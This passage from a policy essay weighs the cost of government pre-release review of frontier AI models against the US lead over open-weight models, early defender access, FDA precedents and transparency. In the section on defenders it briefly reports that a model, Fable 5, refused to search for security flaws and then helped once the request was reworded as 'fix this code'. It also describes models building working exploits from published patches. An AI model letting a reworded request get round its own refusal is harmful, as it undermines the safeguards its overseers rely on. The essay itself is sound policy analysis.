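People who fear that reviews will help China need to show that the delay is large compared with the American lead. Raschka (2026) estimated that lead in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from overall scores by looking back in time, as CAISI did. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

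Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an average gap of four months in overall ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete. For hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a larger figure than the low end of the range in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

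| Estimate | Ability measured | Date in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | May | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, leading open-weight models | Overall | May | 4 months on average |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, leading open-weight models | Length of task | September | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | October | 6 to 7 months |
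| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | December | 93 days |

A delay of 10 days would cut a 93-day lead to 83, and a delay of 30 days would cut it to 63. Losing about a third of the lead could matter to a company competing for customers. In cyber skills, where the government's security concern is greatest, 30 days is only about a seventh of the gap. With either delay, the lead would shrink only once unless the review also slowed the next model.

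These estimates compare public releases, so they probably understate the American technical lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that Z.ai probably releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and have much better unreleased models. Z.ai can use the extra time to improve its scores. This is a good argument that testing time affects competition, but the companies use most of those months for their own work, so abolishing a government review of at most 30 days would not remove most of the delay.

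Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. An advantage of that size should outlast a delay of a few weeks, though Chinese companies have done well with less computing power.

Chinese developers also sometimes delay release. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after announcing the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser write that more than 700 Chinese models had completed the government's filing process by the end of 2025, and conclude that a review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. But that process focuses on content, so it is weak evidence of how long a serious cyber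 review would take.

The US framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, so it may delay one American developer's closed model but not another's open model with similar capabilities. The closed model's developer would lose customers because of the delay, and attackers could still get the capability from the open model.

### What defenders do with a head start

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. The value of this time depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find.

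Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of early access succeeding. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to Mozilla's better techniques for using them, so early access doesn't explain all of it.

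Many open-source projects have had less success because they depend on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The group that handles security reports for many JavaScript projects stopped all work from 17 September to 6 October to give its volunteers a rest (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). The group still published a record number of vulnerabilities in September.

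The security company VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that, after seven months, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

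That count understates the benefit. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than VulnCheck's total for the whole project. The total must therefore leave out much of what partners fixed in their own software. Anthropic also said in May that it was probably missing patches that maintainers had released unannounced. But even if the undercount is large, most of the listed flaws would still be unfixed.

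A 30-day head start leaves little time to find flaws, patch them and install the fixes. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. At that pace, if a model found a flaw on day 10, the fix would arrive on day 24 and users would have six days to install it. The average presumably covers only patched flaws, so the typical wait is longer.

Publishing a fix can make the last step more urgent, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. Open-weight models can do this too. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

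Officials could get more from early access by choosing partners that can repair and update their own systems, and by paying for help with open-source patches. Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. That result is also a reason to avoid long delays for everyone else, since defenders outside the partner group need good models too.

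The June withdrawal took tools away from defenders. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says the method in Amazon's report was to ask Fable 5 to "fix this code" after the model had refused to look for security flaws. Defenders make the same request every day. Officials had a reason to worry, because an attacker could use the answer to locate a flaw. But blocking such requests also makes the model worse at fixing code.

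### How drug reviews got faster

The FDA offers some evidence on how to shorten a review without weakening it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay a fee when they apply for approval, and the agency commits to finishing most reviews by set deadlines. The FDA used the fees to hire hundreds of staff. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

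The faster reviews do not seem to have let through many more dangerous drugs. The same office found that safety problems led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before 1993 and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Withdrawals are so rare that chance could explain the difference. In a 2008 study, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access had saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs had taken away at most 56,000.

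The deadlines may have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, but the researchers found the same pattern in a 2012 study. Reviewers may have rushed as the deadline approached. The drugs that took longest may also have been the hardest to judge, although the researchers tried to allow for such differences.

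For AI, this is a better argument for more testers than for tighter deadlines. Ten reviews at a fee of $2 million each would raise $20 million, more than CAISI's whole budget for 2026. At the invented delay cost of $20 million a day used above, a developer would save money if the fee shortened its delay by two and a half hours. The developer should owe the fee whatever the testers find, as drug companies do. An agency funded by fees may still grow too friendly with the companies that pay them, so Congress would need to provide part of the money.

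A deadline is safer if testers don't have to treat unfinished work as a pass. On day 30, they could report which tests they had not completed, and a separate decision-maker could then choose between a release with limits and a short extension.

### The argument over pace

People who fear losing the lead believe that even modest delays are dangerous because the race is close. RANE, which advises businesses on political risk, warned after the GPT-5.6 preview that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. The estimates above support some concern about long delays for general-purpose models, but much less about tests that finish before a developer is ready to launch.

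Others care more about predictability. A company can plan around a review that always takes 20 days, but not around one that usually takes no time and occasionally removes a product in an afternoon. OpenAI accepted its preview while asking for a repeatable process, and Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association told Axios that the government should treat companies consistently. CEPA wants to know who decides that a threat is serious enough, how good the evidence must be and what process officials follow.

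Some people who build the models want the option of going more slowly. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI supported the aim in a statement that appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

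The signatories were concerned with the speed of development inside the companies, though they did not ask for an immediate pause. A review before release would not give them what they wanted, because it delays the public's access to a finished model rather than development itself. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period between one model and the next is closer to their idea.

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others. A rule that applied to every American developer would solve this problem within the United States, but the companies would still worry about China. Governments could agree on a slowdown only if each could check that the others were complying, so the signatories' interest in tools for doing so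 makes sense even to people who oppose slowing down now.

### Whether openness takes longer

A public report takes time to write, but it doesn't have to delay a release, because testers can give the developer their findings at once and publish the report later. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and published it nine days later. If a developer had to wait for publication, nine more days would cost $180 million at the daily rate used above.

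Publishing the rules before a review should save time. A developer that knows what officials will test can run similar tests itself, fix problems early and submit the right version and documents. It also has less to negotiate. A published scale for rating jailbreaks, for example, might have shortened the dispute over Fable 5.

Some kinds of openness could slow a review. Public consultation on criteria can take months, though officials need to consult only when they write or revise the criteria. A developer that receives written reasons and has a right of appeal may fight a decision it would otherwise have accepted. Such cases should be rare, and a fixed timetable for appeals would limit the delay.

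Nobody has run the same review both openly and secretly and compared the times. The nearest evidence is a review of Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI, who tested it and published their results within seven days of the model's announcement. They ran only a small set of cyber tests and labelled the findings preliminary, then updated the page in August.
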